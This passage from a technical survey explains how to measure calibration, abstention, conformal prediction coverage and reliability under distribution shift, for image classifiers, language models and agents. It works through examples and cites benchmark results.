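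The excess area also depends on accuracy, as Traub and colleagues point out, so a shift that lowers accuracy can change it even if the quality of the ordering stays the same. Researchers nevertheless use it to isolate the quality of the ordering. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026), for example, treats it as comparable between networks of different accuracy. In a large test set, a random ordering has an area of 1 − a and the best ordering has an area of 1 − a + a ln a, so the excess area of a random ordering is −a ln a. This is 0.05 at 95% accuracy, 0.18 at 80% and 0.35 at 50%, although the confidence is equally worthless in all three cases.

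AUROC for errors avoids this, but it doesn't measure how many errors the model makes. A clinic choosing between models needs either both AUROC and accuracy or the generalised area, which combines them.

### Abstention on shifted data

In the satellite experiment, Lehmann and colleagues withheld the 10% of answers in which each model had the least confidence. This raised accuracy among the remaining answers on clean images, but the gain shrank to zero as the cloud thickened, and under sensor noise it became slightly negative for three of the satellite encoders. The cause was confident errors, which withholding the least confident answers can't remove. On average, 9.9% of the test images had moved far from their original representation and received a wrong answer with over 90% confidence.

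However, part of the decline is arithmetic. When a model is wrong most of the time, withholding a tenth of its answers can't help much, even if all of them are wrong. The table shows this limit and the excess area of a random ordering alongside the published averages.

| | Clean | Cloud level 3 | Cloud level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84% | 34% | 15% |
| Largest possible gain from withholding 10% | 9.3 points | 3.8 points | 1.7 points |
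| Excess area | 0.038 | 0.187 | 0.201 |
| Excess area of a random ordering | 0.146 | 0.367 | 0.285 |

The excess area was about a quarter of the random value on clean images, half the random value at level 3 and 70% at level 5. These ratios are rough, because they treat averages over many models as if they came from a single model. They suggest that the ordering deteriorated badly, but that confidence still contained some information under moderate cloud. That information was of little practical use, because removing the errors would have meant withholding two thirds of the answers even with a perfect ordering.

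The same formula explains an odd result under sensor noise, where the excess area fell again at the higher severities. Lehmann and colleagues attribute the fall to accuracy approaching chance, not to any recovery. The excess area for a random ordering peaks at 37% accuracy, and average accuracy had already dropped to 29% when the measured excess area began to fall.

Natural shifts can also make abstention less effective. Rabanser and Papernot found a wider gap to the best ordering of cases on Camelyon17 tissue slides from an unfamiliar hospital. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) reports that one method's accuracy on Camelyon17 slides fell as it abstained on more cases.

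Lehmann and colleagues suggest basing abstention on other signals, such as how far an image's representation lies from those of the training images. *Towards Clear Expectations for Uncertainty Estimation* (Bouvier, Maggio and colleagues, 2022) partly supports this with results from seven tabular datasets. Distance from the nearest training cases was better than any model-based score at recognising cases from a shifted group, with an AUROC of 0.64 compared with 0.45 to 0.58. But the model doesn't necessarily get unfamiliar cases wrong, and for spotting errors, plain confidence had an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.81, which none of the more elaborate scores clearly beat.

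### Who gets the remaining errors

Abstention can raise overall accuracy while lowering it for some groups. For example, a model that detects fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays may rely on the chest tubes that doctors use to drain it. Suppose the model is right on 40 of 100 patients who have fluid but no tube, and is confident in 10 of the 40 right answers and 30 of the 60 wrong ones. If it answers only when confident, its accuracy falls from 40% to 25% for these patients, who may not have been treated yet.

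Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied this problem on five datasets with known spurious correlations. Abstention raised average accuracy on all five, but in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, it lowered accuracy in the worst group. In a dataset of sentence pairs, answering only half the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group, but from 77% to 95% in the next worst. On the other three datasets, the worst group's accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

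A simple model shows why. Measure confidence on a scale where zero means undecided, and give it a plus sign for right answers and a minus sign for wrong ones. If these signed values follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ² within a group, then for answers with confidence t,

odds of being right = exp(2μt / σ²)

If the model is right on more than half the group, μ is positive and more confident answers are more often right. Below half, μ is negative and the relationship between confidence and accuracy reverses. Jones and colleagues prove a more general version of this result.

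They also compared each model with a hypothetical rule that keeps the same numbers of right and wrong answers but picks them without regard to group. The real models did worse than this rule in the worst group. Models trained with Group DRO, which had similar accuracy in every group before abstaining, improved in every group when they abstained. Evaluators should therefore measure accuracy and the share of inputs answered within each group at the chosen threshold, even when worst-group accuracy is good without abstention.

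### How conformal prediction sets work

Instead of withholding an answer, a model can give several. Conformal prediction turns a model's probabilities into sets of labels that contain the true one with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. The share of sets that do contain it is the coverage. The most common version, split conformal prediction, needs labelled cases that the developers did not use for training. With n such calibration cases and a target of 1 − α, it has four steps:

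1. Give each calibration case a score of 1 minus the model's probability for the true label.
2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
3. Take the score in position r = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold q.
4. For a new case, include every label whose probability is at least 1 − q.

With 99 calibration cases and a 90% target, r is 90. If the 90th smallest score is 0.85, each set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.15. A patient with probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 for three diagnoses gets a set containing the first two. If r exceeds n, the set must contain every label, so a 90% target requires at least nine calibration cases to exclude any label.

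The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that every order of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. The new case's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds even if the model is very inaccurate, although its prediction sets will then be large.

The 90% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets. Coverage on future patients varies from one calibration set to another, with a standard deviation of about three percentage points for sets of 99 cases and about one percentage point for sets of 1,000.

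### How coverage fails under shift

A distribution shift breaks exchangeability. In the three-hospital example, a right answer has a score of 0.2 and a wrong one has a score of 0.8. If the developers calibrate in hospital A with a 75% target, q is 0.2 and every set contains one label. Coverage is 80% in A and B but only 60% in C. With a 90% target, q is 0.8 and every set contains both labels, so coverage is 100% in all three hospitals, but the sets don't help the doctor choose between the labels.

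Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, trained networks on tissue slides from three hospitals. The prediction sets reached their target coverage on further slides from those hospitals but not on slides from two new hospitals. Recalibrating on 1,000 labelled images from the new hospitals restored the coverage.

Even a mild shift can make prediction sets less reliable. CIFAR-10.1 is a set of photographs collected to match CIFAR-10 as closely as possible, yet *Backward Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) found that the share of sets that missed the true label at least doubled on it for both models tested. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) found a similar pattern for intervals around predicted numbers. Without a shift, the conformal methods'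 coverage was at least 94.6% on all seven datasets, but it fell under a soft shift and collapsed under a hard one.

Label shift changes overall coverage when coverage differs between classes. Mehrtens and colleagues found that prediction sets for skin images covered harmless moles too often and melanoma too rarely, although overall coverage met the target. For example, if coverage is 95% for moles and 80% for everything else, overall coverage is 90% when moles make up two thirds of the cases but 85% when they make up one third.

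### Weighted conformal prediction

If the evaluator knows how the data have changed, weights can repair the coverage. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) introduced the method. It gives each calibration case an importance weight w, as described earlier. The threshold q is then the smallest value for which

sum of w over cases with scores up to q ≥ (1 − α) × (sum of all w + w_new)

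where w_new is the weight of the new case. With equal weights, this is the ordinary rule.

For example, suppose half the calibration patients are older, and a threshold of 0.7 covers 80% of older patients and all younger ones, or 90% overall. If three quarters of the patients at the new site are older, coverage there falls to 85%. Weighting older calibration patients by 1.5 and younger ones by 0.5 raises the threshold until the sets cover about 90% of patients at the new site.

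*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a similar method for label shift, in which the weights depend on the class. When moving from hospital A to hospital B, ill patients get a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and healthy ones get 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The new patient's label is unknown, so the method tries each candidate label with its own weight. Another remedy is to calibrate a separate threshold for each class, which keeps coverage within each class the same under label shift. However, a rare class may have too few cases for calibration.

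*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) stresses that weighted conformal prediction requires the covariate shift assumption to hold and the evaluator to know the weights or estimate them well. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) notes that uneven weights also shrink the effective sample size and make coverage less predictable. With an effective sample size of about 12, as in the earlier importance-weighting example, the coverage of a 90% set would have a standard deviation of roughly eight percentage points.

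*Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) tests a compromise that caps the largest weights. The task was to recognise 182 animal species in photographs from unfamiliar camera locations, with a target coverage of 80%. Ordinary split conformal prediction fell significantly short on average, while the weighted methods came close. Over 30 trials, the capped version stayed closest to the target.

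### Reading coverage with set size and groups

Including every label in each prediction set guarantees high coverage, so coverage means little without the average set size. Overall coverage can also be high even when coverage is poor for the cases that matter most. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) reports both quantities separately for hard and easy cases. The table gives its results for three methods on artificial data with five classes, a covariate shift and 200 calibration cases. Each cell shows coverage, then average set size.

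| Method | All cases | Hard cases | Easy cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts | 90.2%, 2.24 | 79.0%, 3.90 | 94.6%, 1.58 |
| Learned | 89.8%, 1.99 | 72.8%, 3.45 | 96.5%, 1.42 |
| Renormalized | 90.4%, 1.90 | 76.2%, 3.39 | 96.0%, 1.31 |

All three methods meet the 90% target overall, and "Renormalized" has the smallest sets. But on hard cases the sets omit the true label 21% to 27% of the time, even though they contain more than three of the five labels on average. "Counts" omits it least often on these cases, but its sets are larger.

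Similar but smaller gaps appear in data from real hospitals. You, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, predicted deaths among 106,488 intensive-care patients in 82 American hospitals, with a target coverage of 90%. They split the patients by whether a particular measurement had been recorded. With a logistic regression model and one threshold for all patients, coverage in the worse group differed from the target by an average of 4.0 percentage points. Using a separate threshold for each group reduced this difference to 2.1 points, and using separate thresholds for three levels of predicted risk reduced it to 1.4.

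These figures pool the patients from all test hospitals, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. If coverage in a group is 85% in one hospital and 95% in another of the same size, the pooled figure is exactly the 90% target. When You and colleagues evaluated each hospital separately, the benefit of separate thresholds shrank for all three of their models, and one model did worse with separate thresholds than with a single one.

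Calibrating separately for each group can also worsen coverage when groups are small. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) studied intervals for predicting the course of Alzheimer's disease. Ordinary conformal intervals had too little coverage in 44% of high-risk subgroups, compared with 71% for intervals calibrated separately for each subgroup. In one rare subgroup, the interval shrank to a fifth of its usual width. Methods that do improve coverage in groups often need much larger prediction sets, according to *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026).

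Mehrtens and colleagues warn against abstaining whenever the prediction set doesn't contain exactly one label. Conformal prediction controls coverage across all sets together, not separately for each set size. A clinic that wants a guaranteed accuracy on the cases a model answers should use labelled cases to choose a confidence threshold for that purpose.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

If a model is calibrated on the new data, its mean confidence equals its accuracy, so the evaluator can estimate accuracy without labels. The error of this estimate is the signed gap between mean confidence and accuracy. In the satellite experiment, confidence fell much less than accuracy under moderate cloud, so the estimate would have missed most of the drop.

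Two common methods use labelled ID data to correct the estimate. The difference-of-confidences method takes the ID accuracy and subtracts the drop in mean confidence between ID and OOD data. If a model has 90% accuracy and 95% mean confidence on ID data, and 85% mean confidence on OOD data, its estimated OOD accuracy is 80%. The threshold method chooses a confidence threshold so that the share of ID cases above it equals the ID accuracy. The share of OOD cases above the same threshold is the estimated OOD accuracy. If ID accuracy is 90% and 90% of ID cases have confidence above 70%, the threshold is 70%. If 65% of OOD cases exceed it, the estimated OOD accuracy is 65%.

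Both methods fail in hospital C. Its scores have the same distribution as hospital A's, so any method that uses only the scores must give the same estimate for both hospitals.

Agreement methods estimate accuracy from how often different models make the same prediction. Suppose 70% of the networks from one training procedure call an image a cat and 30% call it a dog, and that 70% of such images really are cats and the rest are dogs. A randomly chosen network is right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Two randomly chosen networks agree with the same probability, so their agreement rate equals the accuracy. But if only half of such images are cats, accuracy falls to 0.50 while agreement stays at 0.58.

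Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, show that the equality between agreement and accuracy follows almost directly from calibration, which must hold on the new data and for all classes, not just the top label. They also find that ensembles become less well calibrated as their members disagree more, which is when an estimate of accuracy would be most useful. Because checking calibration requires labels, they call the approach circular. A later version of the method doesn't assume that agreement equals accuracy. It uses the finding that, across many models, the line relating ID agreement to OOD agreement is often nearly the same as the line relating ID accuracy to OOD accuracy.

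### How well the estimates work

In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten such methods on 1,444 models and 29 OOD datasets. For each dataset, they measured the rank correlation between the models' predicted scores and their true accuracies. The table shows the three methods described above.

| Dataset | Threshold | Difference of confidences | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 (newly collected photographs) | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
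| CIFAR-10-C (artificial corruptions) | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| iWildCam (new camera locations) | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| Camelyon17 (new hospital) | 0.30 | −0.51 | −0.64 |
| Waterbirds (worst group) | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| CelebA (worst group) | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| CheXpert (worst group) | 0.05 | −0.75 | −0.53 |

The methods worked well on artificial corruptions, which earlier studies had mostly used, but were much less reliable on natural shifts. Nine of the ten had a correlation above 0.7 on NICO++, a set of photographs with changed backgrounds. Yu and colleagues suggest that the shift in NICO++ is mostly covariate shift, with little change in P(Y|X).

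Results were worst on the three datasets with subpopulation shift and spurious correlations, where the test set was the worst group. At most one method per dataset had a correlation above 0.7. Yu and colleagues think overconfidence is the cause. In CelebA, for example, a model that has learned to associate blond hair with women can predict with high confidence that a blond man isn't blond. As a check, they predicted accuracy separately for each category of PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches without such a strong spurious correlation. Five methods then had an average correlation of 0.64 to 0.79, depending on the category.

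Spurious correlations are probably not the whole explanation, because each of these worst groups contains only one class, an extreme label shift. One method scores models by how closely their predicted labels match the class frequencies in the ID data. In a group where every person is blond, a better model labels more people blond, so its predictions are further from those frequencies. This would explain why the method ranked the models almost exactly backwards, with a correlation of −0.92 on CelebA and −0.96 on Waterbirds. The PACS check did not include this method.

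A high rank correlation shows that a method can pick the better models, but not that its estimates are accurate. If every estimate were exactly 20 points too high, the correlation would still be 1. Bouvier and colleagues tested the threshold method on their tabular data, where the shifted cases differed in sex, occupation or a similar attribute. Its predictions of the drop in accuracy were off by 1.6 to 8.0 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Accuracy estimated from a random sample of 100 labelled cases from the new site has a standard error of at most five points, whatever the kind of shift.

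## Measuring calibration and consistency in language models

The classifiers in the earlier sections chose from a fixed list of classes and gave each one a probability. A language model writes its answer as text, so an evaluator first has to decide which questions count as OOD, how to obtain a confidence score from the model, and how to tell whether an answer is right.

### What counts as out-of-distribution

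Developers rarely publish all of a large language model's training data, which may include much of the public web, so an evaluator usually can't prove that a question is new to the model. One way to support that claim is to write new questions and keep them secret. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used 200 private multiple-choice questions, all written by hand by the first author. One is about the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. But a new question can still be of a kind the model has seen before, as most new arithmetic problems are.

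Evaluators can also reword or translate a question. If the model gets only one version right, its success probably depended on the wording. A third option is to change the domain, for example from mathematics to summarising conversations. This shift is the easiest to establish when evaluators have fitted a correction such as temperature scaling, because they know which domain they fitted it on, whatever the model was trained on.

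### Where the confidence comes from

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Evaluators can get a confidence score from the model in several ways.

| Source | How to compute it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Multiply the probabilities of the answer's tokens or, for multiple choice, compare those of the option letters | Many commercial models don't reveal them |
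| P(True) | Show the model its own answer, ask whether it is correct, and read the token probability of "true" | Also needs token probabilities |
| Stated confidence | Ask for a percentage | May depend on how the request is worded |
| Agreement | Ask the same question several times and find the share of replies that give the most common answer | Costs several times as much |

The probability of a model's most likely text, its agreement across repeated samples and its stated confidence can differ a lot. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia writes "Canberra" with probability 0.45, "It is Canberra" with 0.25 and "Sydney" with 0.30. The most likely text has a probability of only 0.45, although the model names Canberra 70% of the time. Ten repeats would give an agreement of about 70%, with a standard error of 14 percentage points. If asked how confident it is, the same model might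 write 95%. High agreement doesn't guarantee a right answer, because a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

Whether confidence is measured from a model's probabilities or its stated percentages can change which model looks better calibrated. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), an early Claude model's probabilities were calibrated at least as well as those of GPT-3.5, but its stated percentages were less well calibrated than those of the GPT models.

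Later training can distort token probabilities. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, compared training stages of four small open models on 500 multiple-choice questions. Preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two replies, raised average overconfidence by 9.3 percentage points over the previous stage. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, fine-tuned Llama3-8B on science questions and found that ECE was lowest early in training and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly.

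Evaluators also need a rule for replies without a usable answer or confidence number. ffrench-Constant and colleagues counted each of these replies as a random answer with 25% confidence, because leaving them out would inflate the scores of models that refuse the hardest questions. On one type of question, most refusals were due to copyright rather than uncertainty.

### Graders and answer keys

To decide whether written answers were right, Moon used a language model as the main grader and compared it with a program that looks for accepted answers in the text. On 240 randomly chosen replies, the language model agreed with hand-checked labels 97.1% of the time, and the program agreed 83.8% of the time. Switching to the program changed the outcome of two of the study's seven hypothesis tests.

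Errors in a benchmark's answer key can make a well-calibrated model look overconfident. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used set of very hard expert questions. Of these, 16 had an incorrect or physically impossible reference answer. A model that is right 95% of the time with 95% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but if 16% of its correct answers are marked wrong because of errors in the key, its measured accuracy is about 80% and it looks 15 points overconfident.

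Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues saw this effect in τ-bench, a customer-service test (*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, 2026). Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks. When Rabanser and colleagues removed those tasks, calibration was among the measurements that improved most.

Open-ended replies are even harder to measure, because graders give them a score instead of marking them right or wrong. According to *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), differences between the systems under test explain only 4.1% to 4.5% of the variation in scores on two popular benchmarks graded by language models. Adding graders, unlike adding questions, removes the effect of a single grader's preference for particular systems. On one of the benchmarks, two graders with 30 questions were as reliable as one grader with 153.

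### Calibration on unfamiliar questions

The questions in *ConfidenceBench* cover spatial reasoning, precise calculation, recall of particular words from well-known books, and facts the model cannot know. ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models each question three times, requesting an answer and a confidence percentage, and used the Brier score as their main metric. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best average score, 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. Five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing among four options with 25% confidence.

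Scores such as the Brier score can mislead when used to compare language models. Classifiers that share a test set all predict the same events, such as whether each patient is ill, but each language model predicts whether its own answers are right, so the events differ between models. A model that always writes nonsense and gives it 0% confidence gets a perfect Brier score of zero, while a model that is right half the time and always states 50% confidence gets a worse score of 0.25.

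A skill score is fairer here, with a constant forecast equal to the model's own accuracy as the reference.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Constant forecast | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.28 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.50 |
| Random guesser | 25% | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0 |

Gemini and the volunteer had almost the same Brier score, but the volunteer's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better. The comparison included only one volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question.

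Calibration also varied by question type. Most models were well calibrated on calculations. Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial questions and word recall, but slightly underconfident on the unknowable questions. The best models were also underconfident on the unknowable questions. They tended to state 25% confidence but guessed right far more often, perhaps because some options were more plausible than others.

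Calibration errors are much larger on Humanity's Last Exam. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured the stated confidence of ten models on this benchmark and found ECEs from 0.474 to 0.846. The table shows four of the models. The last column is the average accuracy as the evaluator drops more of the least confident answers, so higher is better.

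| Model | Average confidence | ECE | Brier score | Accuracy after dropping answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.888 | 0.499 | 0.485 | 0.533 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Think | 0.761 | 0.474 | 0.424 | 0.429 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.506 | 0.479 | 0.332 | 0.178 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.907 | 0.841 | 0.774 | 0.049 |

GPT-5-nano has the best Brier score of all ten models, mainly because its stated confidence is much lower. But Gemini-3-Flash would be far more useful to someone who keeps only the most confident answers. Wrong answer keys probably add to every model's ECE, but they can't explain calibration errors this large. Both studies predate the newest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

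### Correcting language-model judges in a new domain

A language-model judge assesses another model's answers. In September 2026, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* reported an audit of 13 judges, each of which estimated the probability that an answer was correct. The answers came from two small models and covered eight domains, including mathematics, code, summaries and general knowledge. The researchers fitted a correction to a judge's probabilities in one domain and tested it in another, 1,176 times.

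The main experiment had eight judges and 448 such transfers. It compared temperature scaling with Platt scaling, which multiplies the log odds by one number and adds another. The table gives the average Brier score on the new domain, the change in log loss, and the share of transfers where the correction worsened the Brier score.

| Correction | Brier score | Change in log loss | Made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
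| None | 0.414 | – | – |
| Platt scaling from the old domain | 0.362 | −2.56 | 34% |
| Temperature from the old domain | 0.267 | −3.87 | 13% |
| Temperature from the seven other domains | 0.251 | −3.92 | 17% |
| Temperature from 16 labels in the new domain | 0.243 | −3.90 | 9% |

The uncorrected judges did much worse than a fixed forecast of 50%, which scores 0.25, and even the best correction did barely better than that forecast. Much of the benefit of temperature scaling probably came from making the judges' forecasts less extreme. Platt scaling also adjusts for how often answers were right in the old domain, and that adjustment can be wrong in the new one.

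For four larger judges, Platt scaling fitted to the old domain raised the average Brier score by 0.018. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only frontier model in the audit, it raised the score by 0.052, while Platt scaling fitted to 16 labels from the new domain lowered it by the same amount. A correction from another domain therefore seems riskier when the judge is already fairly good, though one frontier judge is weak evidence.

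The researchers also tested whether a wide accuracy gap, meaning a large difference in accuracy between the two domains, signals that the correction won't carry over. The gap's correlation with the change in Brier score after Platt scaling was only 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.55. With answers from the second model, it fell to 0.09. Using the same labels to measure both the gap and the outcome would have raised the first correlation to 0.44, which could have made the gap look like a useful signal.

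The accuracy gap between the old and new domains can't show whether a model remains calibrated. Suppose a model gives half its answers a confidence score of 0.25 and the other half 0.75, and these scores exactly match its accuracy in the old domain. They still match in new domain A, but in new domain B, 75% of the low-scoring answers and 25% of the high-scoring answers are correct. Half of all answers are correct in every domain, so the accuracy gap is zero for both A and B, but the calibration error is 0 in A and 0.5 in B.

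The Brier score on 16 labelled cases from the new domain predicted the result better, and this also held for the second model's answers. Importance weighting had no effect because the questions in different domains had almost no overlap. The audit included a formal test that can prove a correction has failed, but even with 1,024 labels it detected only 13% of the failures. A few labels from the new domain are much more useful for fitting a temperature there than for running this test.

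The evidence has limits. Most of the judges were small, all the tasks were in English, and each domain had only 40 questions.

### Penalties for wrong answers

If a right answer earns a point and anything else earns nothing, a model should always guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes taking points away for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the instructions. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs k, and "I don't know" earns 0. A model with a probability p of being right expects

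p − k(1 − p)

from answering. This is positive only if p exceeds k/(1 + k), which is the break-even confidence. It is 50% for k = 1, 80% for k = 4 and 90% for k = 9.

Penalising wrong answers can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A answers all 100 questions and gets 70 right, while model B answers 50 and gets 45 right. A gets more questions right, but with a penalty of k = 4 per wrong answer, A scores 70 − 4 × 30 = −50 and B scores 45 − 4 × 5 = 25. The models tie at k = 1, and B scores higher at any larger penalty.

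Published versions of the rule use different points but often set the same break-even confidence. For a break-even confidence of 80%, the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention can be 1, −4 and 0, or 0.2, −0.8 and 0, as in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026). Dividing the first set by five gives the second, and adding 0.8 to each value in the second gives 1, 0 and 0.8, the form that Moon used. Partial credit for abstaining raises the break-even confidence if the other points stay the same. *I-CALM* (2026) gives 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". The 0.4 raises the break-even confidence from 50% to 70%.

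An evaluator can apply the penalty without telling the model. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) did this with k = 4 to measure how often commercial question-answering products abstain by default. Stating the penalty tests whether the model can adapt to it.

Wang and colleagues varied the stated penalty from 0.1 to 100 points and found that models hardly abstained more as it rose. When they instead applied the break-even rule to each model's stated confidence to decide whether it should answer, all ten models scored better on Humanity's Last Exam at penalties of 10 or more. On a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty, Gemini-3-Flash went from −0.517 to −0.169 and GPT-5-nano from −0.688 to −0.004. But the rule depends on the quality of the stated confidence, and all ten scores stayed below zero, the score a model would get by never answering.

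A high abstention rate doesn't show that a model is following the threshold it was given. Moon gave 1,000 factual questions to 12 versions of small open models, with break-even thresholds stated in the prompt. On 500 of the questions, telling the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 75%. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by less than one point, when it should have raised it. Without it, some models abstained at a low threshold but answered the same question at a higher one, on up to 40% of the questions.

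Moon also applied the threshold outside the model, using a recalibrated P(True). This helped at a threshold of 50% when Moon fitted the recalibration on the same mix of questions. When Moon fitted it on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, the result at 75% was worse than always abstaining. Larger models may respond better to thresholds. Moon cites a test by Adam Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models abstained more at higher thresholds, although at 75% and 90% all four still scored below a model that never answers.

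### Being right every time

A language model can answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. Evaluators therefore distinguish pass@k, the share of questions the model answers correctly at least once in k attempts, from pass^k, the share it answers correctly in all k attempts. When k is 1, both metrics equal ordinary accuracy.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) extends the stricter measure to variants of a question. Its benchmark has 544 easy prompts with text or images, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts form 136 families of four, in which the wording, objects or layout change but the logic stays the same. A model passes a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on all four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers.

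The five best of 18 models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, and each solved every family at least once. Under the strict rule they averaged 85.8%. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that GPT-6.2 Astra had the best result, with 97.8% on single tries and 92.4% under the strict rule. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7% of families, and the weakest model passed 18.6%.

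The strict score depends on how the errors cluster. If a model fails every attempt in 3% of the families and none in the others, it scores 97% on both measures. If it has an independent 3% chance of error on each attempt, its strict score is 0.97^16, or about 61%. Independent errors would give Astra a strict score of about 70%. Its actual score is 92.4%, so most of its errors fall in a few families.

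Like worst-group accuracy, this score measures the worst case, since one wrong answer out of 16 fails the whole family. The score falls as the evaluator adds attempts or variants, even if the model stays the same. If each answer had an independent 3% chance of being wrong, the score would be 89% with four answers per family and 14% with 64. The score is also very sensitive to grading errors. If a grader wrongly rejected 1% of right answers at random, a perfect model would pass only 85% of the families. With 136 families, a score of 86% has a standard error of about three points, which is too large to separate models with similar scores.

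The scores don't estimate how often models fail on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four attempts. Some of those errors were probably due to chance. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress by frontier models over six months, but part of that could come from choosing questions that were hard for earlier models. "Easy" is also relative, since Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, lower than the best models.

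Average accuracy can also hide how sensitive a model is to the format of a question. *Measured or Real?* (2026) tested 15 models on 2,365 school science questions under 32 combinations of wording, option order and number of worked examples in the prompt. Two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2-0.5B, both averaged about 61%, but the first model's accuracy ranged over 26 percentage points and the second's over 8. Most of the variation came from the number of examples in the first model and from the wording in the second, so a test that varied only the wording would have missed most of the first model's variation.

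### Reliability metrics for agents

An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, for example by searching the web or changing a customer's booking. Rabanser and colleagues propose 12 metrics for agents' consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and on the 26 τ-bench tasks without known errors.

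To measure consistency, they ran each task five times and computed

consistency = average of (2s − 1)²

where s is the share of successful runs for a task. A task contributes 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if one run differs from the rest, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. An agent that succeeds half the time at random has an expected score of 0.2 with five runs, not zero. An agent that always fails has a perfect score, so consistency means little without accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models know more ways to approach a task, but smaller models may also just fail more dependably.

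One measure of robustness to rewording is accuracy on reworded tasks divided by accuracy on the original ones, capped at 1. This ratio can hide inconsistency on individual tasks. If an agent solves one half of the tasks in the original wording and only the other half after rewording, the ratio is 1, although the agent solves no task in both versions. A pass^k score over the two wordings would be zero.

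Predictability was measured by asking each agent how confident it was after finishing a task. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. The ability to tell successes from failures, measured by AUROC, generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it fell for some of the newest models. Most models coped well with technical faults such as failed requests, but many remained sensitive to rewording. Overall reliability rose only slightly over the 24 months, far less than accuracy did.

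Small differences between agents' scores are weak evidence that one agent is better. On 26 tasks, a success rate of 70% has a standard error of about nine points, and *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns that rankings of agents also vary with the choice of tasks, their difficulty and the grader. How reliable an agent needs to be depends on its use. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant when a person reviews its work, but unacceptable when nobody does.

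## Comparing metrics across benchmarks

A benchmark is a dataset together with a metric for ranking models or training methods on it. Researchers usually report results on several benchmarks, and a method that ranks first on one often ranks lower on another. This happens partly because most metrics change with the difficulty of the task, the number of groups or the size of the test set, and partly because benchmarks may test different kinds of robustness even when their creators describe them in the same words.

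### Accuracy on the line

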